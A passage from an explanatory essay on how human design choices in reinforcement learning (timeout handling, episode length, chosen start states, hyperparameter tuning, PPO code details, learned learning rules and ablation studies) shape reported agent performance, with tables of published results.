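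Suppose a hopper moves steadily and earns 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its current state is worth 100 points if it can continue forever. In the middle of an episode, the target for the network's estimate of that value is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. At the time limit, a program that treats the timeout as a true ending sets the target to 1. The hopper's position and speed can be identical in both cases, so the network receives contradictory targets for the same input and learns a value in between. The problem gets worse as the hopper improves, because it reaches the time limit more often.

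If the limit is part of the task, the solution is to give the agent the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can wait for no reward or jump for 1 point into a trap, where it loses 1 point at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent can't learn this without knowing the time. When the researchers added the remaining time to the inputs of a standard learning algorithm on simulated control tasks, both performance and stability improved significantly. With episodes of 300 steps, the Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

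That behaviour is useless to anyone who wants a robot that keeps going. If the limit exists only for training, the program should still stop the episode at the timeout, but add the discounted estimate for the next situation as if play had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. With this change, an agent trained in episodes of 200 steps, less than two seconds of simulated time, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another agent learned to push a cube to one target after another. It trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and far outperformed the standard version in tests of 1,000 steps.

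Handling timeouts incorrectly can also lead researchers to blame the wrong component. Zhang and Sutton had shown that a large store of past steps can greatly slow learning, in a simple maze among other examples. Pardo and colleagues repeated the maze experiment and got the same result, but when they handled timeouts correctly, learning was much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered.

### Game length and human records

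Time limits also affect claims that an agent plays better than people. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard Atari test suite, limited each game to five minutes. Many later papers allowed 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time, so the longer limit alone multiplies the score by about six. Toromanoff and colleagues also point out that several leading agents had almost identical scores in such games because they all played until time ran out.

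Human record holders, by contrast, often played for several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues collected the world records for 58 games and compared them with the scores of Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under three limits on episode length. The percentages are scaled so that 100% is the world record.

| Limit on game length | Rainbow, median score | Rainbow, records beaten | Rainbow-IQN, median score | Rainbow-IQN, records beaten |
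|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Whether these agents beat any records depended on the time limit, but the limit made little difference to their median score. The choice of human benchmark affected the median far more. On the older scale, where 100% is the score of the human tester in the DQN study, Rainbow's published median was about 200%, while the median world record is about 4,400%. These figures describe agents from 2019, but any claim of superhuman play depends on which human is the benchmark and how much playing time is allowed.

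Removing the limit also causes problems. In BattleZone, a fault in the emulator could freeze the game, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore stop a game after five minutes without reward. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still prefers a limit of 30 minutes, partly because agents in games such as Kangaroo can go in circles forever. The five-minute rule would not stop an agent that earns points by going in circles. Toromanoff and colleagues saw such a loop in Bank Heist, where the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out.

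### Starting in the middle

Designers can also help an agent by choosing where its episodes start. Suppose a task has six stages, and a random policy gets through each with a probability of 1 in 10. An agent that always starts at the beginning completes the task about once in a million attempts. If each episode starts at a randomly chosen stage, the agent reaches the end about once in 54 attempts. Chosen starts are guidance because they don't change how a perfect player would act in any given situation, but they can determine whether an agent ever finds a reward.

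DQN received very little help of this kind. According to Roderick and colleagues, each episode began with a random number of idle frames, up to 30. This only slightly varied the fixed start, which an agent might otherwise exploit by memorising moves.

DeepMimic goes much further and starts each episode at a random moment of the recorded movement. In a backflip, for example, the character may start in mid-air and practise the landing before it has learned to take off. When the researchers used a fixed start instead, performance fell most on movements with a long airborne phase, such as the backflip. They tested all the trained policies from a fixed start, which showed that those trained from random starts could perform the whole movement.

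*DiffMimic* (2023) measured the effect with a different learning method, which uses the simulator's equations to work out how to improve the policy. The figures show how many millions of simulated steps the agent needed before it could keep going for 20 seconds without falling.

| Movement | Start at the beginning | Random start from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 14.88 | 3.82 |
| Cartwheel | 13.92 | 4.72 |
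| Walk | 7.92 | 1.55 |

Chosen starts help with more than acrobatics, since walking benefited proportionally at least as much as the backflip. But they were not sufficient, as the method failed to learn with random starts alone or with random starts and early termination.

In other tasks, starting episodes from states in a demonstration can be unhelpful or even harmful. *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration* (2023) removed these starts from a system for handling cloth, together with the reward for matching the expert's states, and final performance rose by around 10%. The cloth tasks took only three steps, so the agent had no distant stages to reach. *InterMimic* (2025), which trains simulated people to handle objects, found that errors in the recordings can make attempts from some starting points fail at once. It therefore also stores situations from the agent's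 own earlier attempts and starts some episodes there. *DeVI* (2026) learns from generated videos, which do not give the object's exact position and orientation at each moment. Half of its episodes start just before the hand touches the object, when the object is still in its original place, and this worked better than always starting at the first frame.

When an episode starts from a recording, the agent begins in a situation that a human performer reached. The agent has therefore used human demonstrations, even if it never copies a recorded action. DeepMimic doesn't claim otherwise, since its purpose is imitation.

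Go-Explore, a 2019 program for games with rare rewards, takes its starting points from its own play. When it reaches a new part of a game, it saves the emulator's state so that it can later explore from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it doesn't have to repeat a long and dangerous journey each time. This requires no human demonstrations, but it needs an emulator that can return to any earlier moment, which human players don't have. Toromanoff and colleagues note that Go-Explore achieved its record scores on Montezuma's Revenge by removing randomness during training. Go-Explore's designers concluded that the field needs tests both with and without randomness during training. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the same conditions in training and testing, because that is closer to real tasks.

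Outside a simulator, nobody can restore a saved state. A fallen robot stays on the floor unless it can get up by itself or a person or a purpose-built machine lifts it. If it pushes an object off the table, it can't practise again until somebody puts the object back. Engineers can train a second policy to undo the work of the first, but then they have to specify what counts as a proper reset and reward it. The robot that Javed and colleagues built for Atari largely avoids the problem, because only the game has to start again. Researchers who claim that a robot learned to walk or handle objects by itself should state how often people reset it.

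## Tuning, code details and the choice of results to report

Somebody had to choose settings such as a frame skip of 4, a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward clipping range of −1 to 1. Researchers call these settings *hyperparameters*. People usually find good values by trying several and keeping the ones that scored best, so a setting can carry knowledge about the tasks even if nobody can explain why it works.

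A poor choice of settings can prevent learning almost entirely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Hopper with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The agents scored 2,790 on average when the policy network had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units, with all other settings unchanged. The larger network might have worked with other settings, which someone would have had to find.

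### What a search costs and what it passes on

Suppose a team tunes an Atari agent on a single game. It tries four learning rates, three discount factors and three sizes for the store of past steps, for a total of 36 combinations. Because results vary by chance, the team trains three agents with each combination, each for the usual 200 million frames.

| | Training runs | Frames | Playing time at normal speed |
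|---|---|---|---|
| Search for settings | 108 | 21.6 billion | 11.4 years |
| Run described in the paper | 1 | 200 million | 39 days |

The paper can truthfully report that its agent learned the game in 39 days of play. Every run began with new random weights, so no experience from the other runs reached that agent directly. The search passed on only the choice of one combination out of 36, or about five bits of information. That choice can determine whether the agent learns at all, as network size did in Hopper, although defenders of the claim can fairly say that five bits cannot contain a strategy for Breakout.

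Some papers disclose their searches. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that can consult an expert, allowed each method 30 trials, each with 20 runs of a million steps. Each method could therefore use up to 600 million steps, though weak trials were stopped early. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how performance depends on the amount of searching. It trained 16 policies with each of 60 combinations of settings, then simulated a search among them. The expected success rate was 80% after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200, not counting the training of the 960 policies.

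Henderson and colleagues found that papers often don't report which values the researchers tried. The search is even harder to trace when settings are inherited from earlier work. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) write in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that researchers typically take their settings from earlier methods or tune them for the new one. A team that uses "standard settings" may have done no tuning of its own and still benefit from years of other people's tuning. That benefit has limits. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* points out that moving from video games to robotics usually requires a good deal of new tuning.

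### Tuning games and test games

The Atari suite is meant to test whether one method can learn many different tasks. It tests this less well when people choose the settings by looking at scores on the same games, because the final scores then partly measure how well people adapted the method to those games. Machado and colleagues found that researchers sometimes tuned on the entire suite, and in some cases separately for each game. Tuning for each game is the more serious problem for a claim of general learning, because people then adapt the method to each task. DQN's designers avoided this by using practically the same settings for every game.

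Machado and colleagues recommend a remedy that dates from the first Atari benchmark. Researchers choose settings on a few tuning games, fix them, and then test the agent on the remaining games. Good results on the test games therefore cannot come from settings chosen to suit them individually. The original tuning games were Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which leaves 55 of the 60 games in the standard suite for testing.

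The separation works only if researchers don't return to the settings after seeing the test scores. It also cannot remove what all the games have in common, such as the console's graphics and joystick. And it doesn't reduce the work of searching for settings, which Machado and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

Whether this tuning matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) describes two purposes. Some researchers want the best possible policy for a simulator, as the AlphaGo team wanted the best Go player, and may use as many parallel copies and trial runs as they can. Others use the simulator as a stand-in for a real setting, such as a data centre, where the agent has one environment and its mistakes during learning count. A large grid search has no equivalent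 there. A search for settings therefore does little to undermine the claim that a program reached superhuman Go without human games, but more to undermine the claim that a program can learn by itself in an unfamiliar world.

### Which runs and which moment

People also choose which results to publish. DQN's published score for each game came from the best policy saved during a single training run. Machado and colleagues object that reporting the best policy hides instability. In Centipede, for example, the linear learner with Blob-PROST features reached a high score early and then got much worse, but a report of its best policy would show only the peak. Vandergrift and colleagues consider the practice reasonable for solving a simulator, because people can save the best policy and keep using it. But if an agent has to keep learning after deployment, any later decline is also part of its performance.

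Machado and colleagues also repeated the DQN experiment with five runs per game and random repeats of actions. In Asterix, the average score fell from 3,423 after 100 million frames to 2,867 after 200 million, and the standard deviation between runs at the end was 1,355. DQN had its highest score at the end of training in only 35 of the 60 games. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the previous 100 episodes at several fixed points in training, so that researchers can't choose which moment to report.

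Selecting the best of many results inflates a score even when no settings are better than the others. Suppose 36 combinations of settings are equally good, and their scores average 100 and vary by chance in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If a team runs each combination once, the highest score will be about 121 on average, but new runs with the settings that produced it will average 100. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* guarded against this by training 50 to 100 new agents with the chosen settings for its final results.

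Henderson and colleagues showed how much chance can matter by training ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with identical settings but different random seeds. A *random seed* is a number that determines a run's initial weights and its other random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the results in each. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave a probability of 0.0016 for a difference of that size arising by chance. Ten runs can form 126 such pairs of groups, so the experiment shows that a misleading comparison is possible, but not how common it is. Small samples were normal at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some reported only their best runs.

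One honestly reported success is enough to show that a system *can* learn a task without demonstrations. Selective reporting matters more for claims that a method learns reliably or better than another.

### PPO without its code details

Settings tend to appear in a table, but other choices appear only in the code. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured what those choices contributed to PPO.

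PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, collects experience with the current policy and then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. If the policy changes too much at once, the experience no longer describes how the agent behaves. PPO's predecessor, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), prevents this with an expensive calculation that limits the average difference between the old and new policies. PPO uses a simpler objective:

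$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $A$ is how much better than expected the action was, and $\rho$ is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's advantage over TRPO.

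Engstrom and colleagues found nine further changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards and observations, sets the initial weights in a particular way and gradually lowers the learning rate. They first tested all 16 combinations of four of these changes, choosing the best learning rate for each. Three of the four were needed for the highest scores.

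They then added the code details to TRPO and removed them from PPO. The table shows average returns on three simulated bodies, with each average taken over at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

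On Hopper, the code details added 371 points to PPO and 423 to TRPO, while switching from TRPO to PPO added only 47 points with the details and 99 without them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat ordinary PPO by 224 points, so the choice of algorithm mattered there, but in the opposite direction from the usual account. The comparison slightly favors TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of details and added one of their own. They also removed the clipping from PPO and tuned the rest. That version scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as ordinary PPO, but did worse on Walker2d.

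None of the nine details contains a fact about walking. They are very general solution guidance, and someone defending a claim of learning "from scratch" can treat them as part of the learning algorithm, which is a given in any such claim. But readers who know only the published algorithm will credit the wrong component for the results.

The problem has persisted. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Hundal and colleagues traced the differences mainly to inconsistencies in the code. When they repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of another algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

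### Fifty choices and a designed starting point

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tried to map the whole range of such choices for PPO and related algorithms. They wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies. Even that covers a tiny part of the possibilities, since only two options for each of 50 choices would give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

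When Andrychowicz and colleagues picked every option at random, the agents learned little or nothing. A single badly scaled setting can block learning, and a random combination of many settings is likely to include at least one. If each of 50 settings had a 5% chance of blocking learning, only about 8% of random combinations would avoid the problem. So to study how much tuning matters, the researchers had to start from settings close to the published defaults for PPO, which came from earlier tuning. They then varied a few related choices at a time.

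They also found that training went much faster when the initial policy chose small actions, centred on zero and almost independent of what the agent observed. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer achieves most of this, and this change alone raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Such an agent still starts "from random weights", with no learned behaviour, but its designers have chosen what its first random movements look like.

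Good choices also differed between tasks. Rescaling the network's estimates of future reward was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but hurt performance on Walker2d. A team that tunes this choice for each simulated body gives the algorithm task-specific help, even though the code contains no explicit information about the body.

### Learning the learning rule

One reply is that the design can itself be learned. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained a learning rule on toy environments, and the rule also worked to some extent on Atari games. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched through small programs that could serve as an agent's training objective. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the principle behind DQN's update. Starting from DQN, it found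 variants that did well on other tasks, including Atari games.

The most successful learned rule so far is DiscoRL, which a Google DeepMind team including David Silver published in *Nature* in 2025. People wrote DQN's formula for the target that training moves each estimate towards, whereas in DiscoRL a second neural network, the *meta-network*, produces the targets. According to the project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the meta-network receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. Some of these predictions have no meaning assigned in advance.

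The meta-network begins with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from it at the same time, each in its own environment. The program measures how well the agents perform after their updates, calculates which changes to the meta-network would have led to more reward, and makes them. After many such adjustments, the team freezes the meta-network and uses it to train new agents from random weights.

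The team trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. It then trained a second version, Disco103, on all three collections and tested both versions on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms across its benchmarks, and it improved with more varied training environments. Testing on separate environments applies the separation of tuning and test games to a whole learning rule, and provides better evidence of generality than most hand-tuned algorithms have.

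People still chose the human-designed environments and made reward in them the measure of a good rule. They also fixed the form of the rule. According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Disco103 represents its value estimates with 601 fixed categories and a hand-written formula that compresses large numbers. The search was also far larger than any grid search described above. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, puts it at about 34 billion steps for Disco57, and at 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores for Disco103. A new agent trained with Disco103 starts with random weights, but its learning rule was derived from experience in 103 games.

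Later tests of how well the rule carries over had mixed results. One experiment in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* reversed the effects of the actions in a small game. Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, but its lead disappeared when both could store the same number of past steps. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning, a condition that was absent when the rule was discovered. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, these agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for a multi-agent version of PPO. In a short navigation task, however, a Disco103 team improved although the agent's own contribution got slightly worse.

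Gaspard asked whether the human-designed games are necessary. In GREMLIN, random neural networks determine how each game's state changes and what earns reward. The experiment followed DiscoRL's procedure with 16 such games, small networks and 225 million steps. Gaspard then trained new agents on six familiar tasks, using the console's memory as input for the Atari games.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
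|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q\*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in all six tasks, so a rule can learn something useful from games that no person designed individually. It did worse than DQN in all of them, after a single discovery run with a small budget. Disco103 beat DQN in only two tasks, although its creators had developed it with larger networks that learned from images. Human design also remained in GREMLIN's random games, because Gaspard chose the form of the reward and kept only games in which a variant of DQN, an algorithm written by people, could beat simple action patterns.

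Other researchers now let language models write the learning algorithms. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which a language model writes complete update rules and the program keeps those that perform well across environments. These rules were competitive with existing algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from working code for PPO, DQN and SAC, another standard algorithm, and reports improvements to all three. Like Eureka, both methods automate the trial and error but depend on the human knowledge in a language model. DiscoRL's meta-network, by contrast, starts from random weights.

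## Testing by replacing one design choice at a time

The most direct way to measure how much a human design choice contributed to an agent's performance is to change that choice, keep everything else the same and train again. Researchers call this an *ablation*. A well-planned ablation can also show whether a person had to make that choice at all.

### The procedure

The tester starts with a complete system and replaces one human-designed component, keeping the rest of the code, the other settings and the training budget the same. The tester often can't delete the component, because every agent has to act at some rate and give future rewards some weight. Two kinds of substitute are useful. A *neutral* substitute uses what the task specifies, such as the unmodified score or a decision on every frame. A *learned* substitute lets the agent find its own setting during training.

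Testing both a neutral substitute and a learned one is more informative than testing either alone. If the score collapses with the neutral substitute and recovers with the learned one, the agent needed the component but didn't need a person to set it. If the learned substitute also falls short, the human choice probably contains something useful that the learning method failed to find. If neither substitute changes the score, this system did not need the component.

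The comparison should cover many tasks, because a choice that helps in one game can hurt in another. It should also use many random seeds, because agents with the same design can perform very differently by chance. The last step is to test the whole system, with its settings unchanged, on tasks it wasn't tuned for. A component that works because it suits the original tasks may lose its advantage or do harm on the new ones.

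Replacing one component at a time tends to favor the original, because people usually tuned the rest of the system around it. This bias is hard to avoid, since retuning the system for each substitute would be fairer but take much more compute.

### Four replacements on 57 Atari games

Hessel and colleagues came close to this procedure in their 2019 study, whose results on the discount factor appear above. They used an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and an estimate of the return that helps improve it. The main version of their agent learned counterparts to four of DQN's fixed choices. They then replaced one learned counterpart at a time with DQN's fixed choice or a neutral substitute, and kept the other three.

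For each version, they trained a separate agent on each of the 57 games with eight seeds. They averaged the scores for each game, then compared the versions by their median score across games, on a scale based on human scores. No agent received the number of lives.

| Fixed choice | Learned counterpart | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every action four times | The agent chooses an action and how often to repeat it, up to six times | Fixed, by very little |
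| Hand-tuned discount factor | The agent adjusts the discount factor during training | Learned, slightly |
| Reward clipping | PopArt, which rescales the learning targets | Fixed, clearly |
| Small grey pictures in a stack of four | A recurrent network that receives full-size colour pictures one at a time | Learned |

The neutral substitutes show which of these functions the agents needed. Agents that learned from unmodified rewards or from undiscounted returns did very poorly overall. The agent therefore needed a shorter horizon than the task specified, but it could find a suitable discount factor without a person's help. Agents that chose a new action on every frame kept up with the others for the first 100 million frames but stopped improving earlier. Hessel and colleagues suspect that holding an action for longer helps an agent explore.

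They had also tried the learned versions on tiny problems, where they could test many fixed values. In a corridor of nine positions, fixed discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. An agent that started with a discount factor of 0.95 learned to lower it and did as well as the best fixed setting.

Clipping is the exception, because replacing it with PopArt lowered performance. This suggests that clipping does more than keep updates to a manageable size. Hessel and colleagues suggest that maximising how often rewards arrive, with little regard for their size, is a good rule of thumb in many Atari games. Doing so may also lead to behaviour that makes learning easier, for example by changing how the agent explores or how much risk it takes. They did not test these explanations. The rule of thumb fails in several games, including Centipede, where agents with clipping got stuck with poor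 policies and PopArt did much better.

The advantage of clipping also depends on the agent, since PopArt had matched it overall in van Hasselt and colleagues' earlier experiments.

The replacement for image processing also used a recurrent network, which can remember events from before the last four pictures, so the agent's success doesn't prove that shrinking and greying the screen did any harm. The result does show that an agent can learn to cope with flickering objects without code that merges frames.

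The learned counterparts are human designs too. People wrote the rule for adjusting the discount factor, chose how fast to adjust it and limited the repeats to six. These choices are more general than the ones they replaced, since none of them specifies how far ahead an Atari player should look.

### Tasks for which nobody had tuned the agents

Finally, Hessel and colleagues compared the agent with all four learned components against one with all four fixed choices on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physical control problems. They used 28 tasks with eight seeds each. They did no further tuning and made only two necessary changes. They removed the convolutional layers, because the observations were no longer pictures, and adapted the output to continuous actions.

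The agent with learned components did much better on average, and it did better on all ten of the tasks where the two agents differed most. It also beat, on average, an agent that other researchers had tuned for this suite, though the tuned agent did better on a few tasks.

So the fixed choices had looked about as good as the learned ones on Atari partly because they suited those games. The experiment compared only the complete sets of choices, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the trouble. Rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them changes nothing. In all but one task the agent can recover the full state from its observations, so a longer memory should make little difference. The fixed repeats and the fixed discount factor are therefore the most likely causes, although PopArt's rescaling may also have helped the learned version.

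These results bear on DQN's claim to generality, because using the same settings for every game rules out tuning for each game but not tuning for Atari as a whole. The adaptive agent is not fully general either, because it learned from 16 copies of each environment running in parallel, which Hessel and colleagues concede is not always possible in real applications.

### Environment choices for simulated walkers

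Hessel and colleagues mostly varied parts of the agent and the code around it, while Reda and colleagues kept the learning algorithm fixed and varied the environment. They trained simulated bodies to walk or run with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and averaged ten runs for each setting. For torque limits, they relied on Farzad Abdolhosseini's 2019 experiments, which used PPO instead.

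| Choice | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Added the joints' positions in space | Humanoid learned faster but ended at the same level; Walker2D hardly changed |
| Observations | Removed signals for contact with the ground | Ant, which has six contact points, got worse; three simpler bodies did not |
| Starting states | Widened the range of starting poses | Lower scores for most bodies, but sturdier policies |
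| Reward | Set the bonus for staying upright to 0, 1 or 5 | 1 was clearly best for Walker2D |
| Control frequency | Held each action for more simulator steps | Best value was 1 for Hopper and Walker2D, 2 for Ant, 3 or 4 for Humanoid |
| Termination | Stopped treating timeouts as true endings | Large gains, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah |
| Actions | Target angles instead of torques | Often faster at first, sometimes worse in the end |
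| Torque limits | Multiplied the limits by 0.6 to 1.6 | Higher limits earned more reward; below a threshold the body could not walk |

The results for starting states were the most striking. In the standard environment, every episode begins in nearly the same pose, with each joint angle within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of zero. Walker2D policies trained and tested from these poses scored 2,459. The same policies scored 10 when they started from anywhere in the joints' full range, while policies trained on the full range scored 585 in that test.

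Training from a narrow range of starting poses made the standard task easier to learn, but the resulting policies could walk only from poses close to those used in training. Saying that the agent "learned to walk" would be true of the standard test but misleading about a wider range of starting poses. For HalfCheetah, however, narrow training did no harm. When tested from the full range of poses, policies trained on the narrow range scored 2,118, slightly more than the 2,002 scored by policies trained on the full range. Reda and colleagues think that a body like HalfCheetah's quickly settles into similar positions wherever it starts.

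Without a bonus for staying upright, Walker2D tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it stood still. A small exact calculation shows why behaviour can change so abruptly with a reward. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a robot that collects empty cans and has either a high or a low battery. In one of their examples, searching earns 1 point and leaves a high battery low with a probability of 0.7. Recharging earns nothing and makes the battery high again. The discount factor is 0.9. If the robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, the value of a high battery is

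$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.3\,V + 0.7 \times 0.9\,V) \approx 6.13$$

and a low battery is worth 0.9 × 6.13 = 5.52. The robot can also wait for people to bring it cans, which earns $w$ points per step and uses no battery. Waiting forever is worth $w/(1-0.9) = 10w$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.5 therefore changes nothing about the best policy. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a robot with a low battery stop recharging and wait forever. A tester who tried only 0 and 0.5 would conclude that the waiting reward doesn't matter. It is therefore safer to try several replacement values than one.

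The result for actions differs from Peng and van de Panne's, whose simulated animals did better with target angles. Their policies imitated a recorded motion, and Reda and colleagues explain that the recording supplies good default angles for the policy to adjust. A policy that must find a gait by itself has no such defaults. The standard environments, including their rewards and starting poses, were also built around torques. With target angles, Walker2D easily learned to hold one posture and collect the survival bonus, so Reda and colleagues had to change a second design choice as well, first training it from a wider range of starting poses.

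Larger losses appear in Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. They took three popular simulated robot tasks and removed one piece of human design at a time. They then judged every trained policy in a version of the task with all this help removed. These are their results for a humanoid:

| Training environment | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
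| All human design choices | 7,554 | |
| Only the basic reward | 5,237 | 2,317 |
| Raw actions | 67 | 7,487 |
| Raw observations | 0 | 7,554 |
| No early termination | 705 | 6,849 |
| One fixed starting state | 5,735 | 1,819 |

The loss from using raw actions shows how much a neutral substitute can exaggerate the role of human design. The humanoid's original actions were already torques, and the designers had only scaled them. Without the scaling, the network's small outputs went straight to the motors as torques. The fall from 7,554 to 67 shows that someone or something must choose a sensible scale, but not that this requires much knowledge of walking.

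Some of the designers' choices lowered performance or barely affected it. A simulated hand that had to turn an object scored 38,777 with all the designers' choices, but 141,155 when it trained with a single goal position instead of varied ones. For a four-legged robot, removing early termination made almost no difference.

### Why human design has no percentage share

The five losses in the humanoid table add up to 26,026, more than three times the score itself, so they can't be shares of it. Several components were each necessary for most of the score, so the same points are counted as lost each time one of them is removed.

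An invented example with two components makes the problem easier to see. Suppose an agent gets these scores with and without frame skip and reward clipping:

| | Without frame skip | With frame skip |
|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 10 | 15 |
| With clipping | 20 | 90 |

If the designers add frame skip first, it raises the score by 5 points, from 10 to 15. If they add it after clipping, it raises the score by 70, from 20 to 90. Similarly, clipping adds 10 points if it comes first and 75 if it comes after frame skip. Both figures for each component are correct. Of the total gain of 80 points, frame skip produces 5 alone, clipping produces 10 alone, and the remaining 65 appear only when the agent has both, which researchers call an *interaction*.

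Such interactions are common. Hessel and colleagues describe a chain of them that begins with action repeats. Suppose a game awards one point every four frames. With four-frame repeats and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns one point per decision, for an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With eight-frame repeats, it earns two points per decision and the expected return becomes 200. The agent now looks twice as far ahead in game time, and a learning rate chosen for targets of about 100 is applied to targets of 200. Lowering the discount factor to 0.98 restores the old return, since 2/(1 − 0.98) = 100. A test meant to change only the action repeats therefore also changes the agent's horizon and the size of its updates.

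One way to get a single number for each component is to average the gain from adding it over all the orders in which designers could have added the components. In the invented example, frame skip gets (5 + 70)/2 = 37.5 points and clipping gets (10 + 75)/2 = 42.5, which add up to the gain of 80. This average is called the *Shapley value* and comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of cooperation. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the settings of machine learning programs.

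Averaging each component's contribution over the possible orders is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The contributions add up to the total, components with equal effects get equal credit, and a component that never changes the score gets none. The fourth condition is that when two games (tables of scores for every combination of components) are combined, the credits combine in the same way. Anyone who accepts these conditions therefore has a reason to average over the orders instead of choosing one.

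The Shapley value doesn't show how an agent would score if one component were missing. Suppose a second agent scores 10 with neither aid, 47.5 with frame skip alone, 52.5 with clipping alone and 90 with both. Its Shapley values are also 37.5 and 42.5, but its two aids don't interact. Without clipping, it would still score 47.5, while the first agent would fall to 15. Wever and colleagues explain that the Shapley value hides each interaction by dividing it equally among the components involved. They therefore also calculate values for pairs and larger groups. In their tests on tuning problems, single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement, so testing pairs may often be enough.

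The measured effect of a design choice also depends on what it is compared with. In Hessel and colleagues' experiments, clipping rewards helped a great deal compared with leaving them unmodified, but much less compared with using PopArt. No agent is entirely free of human design, so none can serve as a natural baseline.

Interactions can also make a necessary job look unnecessary. Suppose an agent has both a stack of pictures and a recurrent memory, and either is enough to detect motion. Removing either one alone has no effect, so a tester who changes one component at a time would conclude that the agent doesn't need information about the past. Only removing both would show that it does.

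It is hard to say what share of an agent's ability comes from human design rather than learning, because most of the final score depends on both together. A well-designed agent plays badly without training, and an agent without a reward has nothing to learn from. Researchers can definitively answer a narrower question by replacing one component of a system, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring how far the score falls.

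### Searching over whole designs

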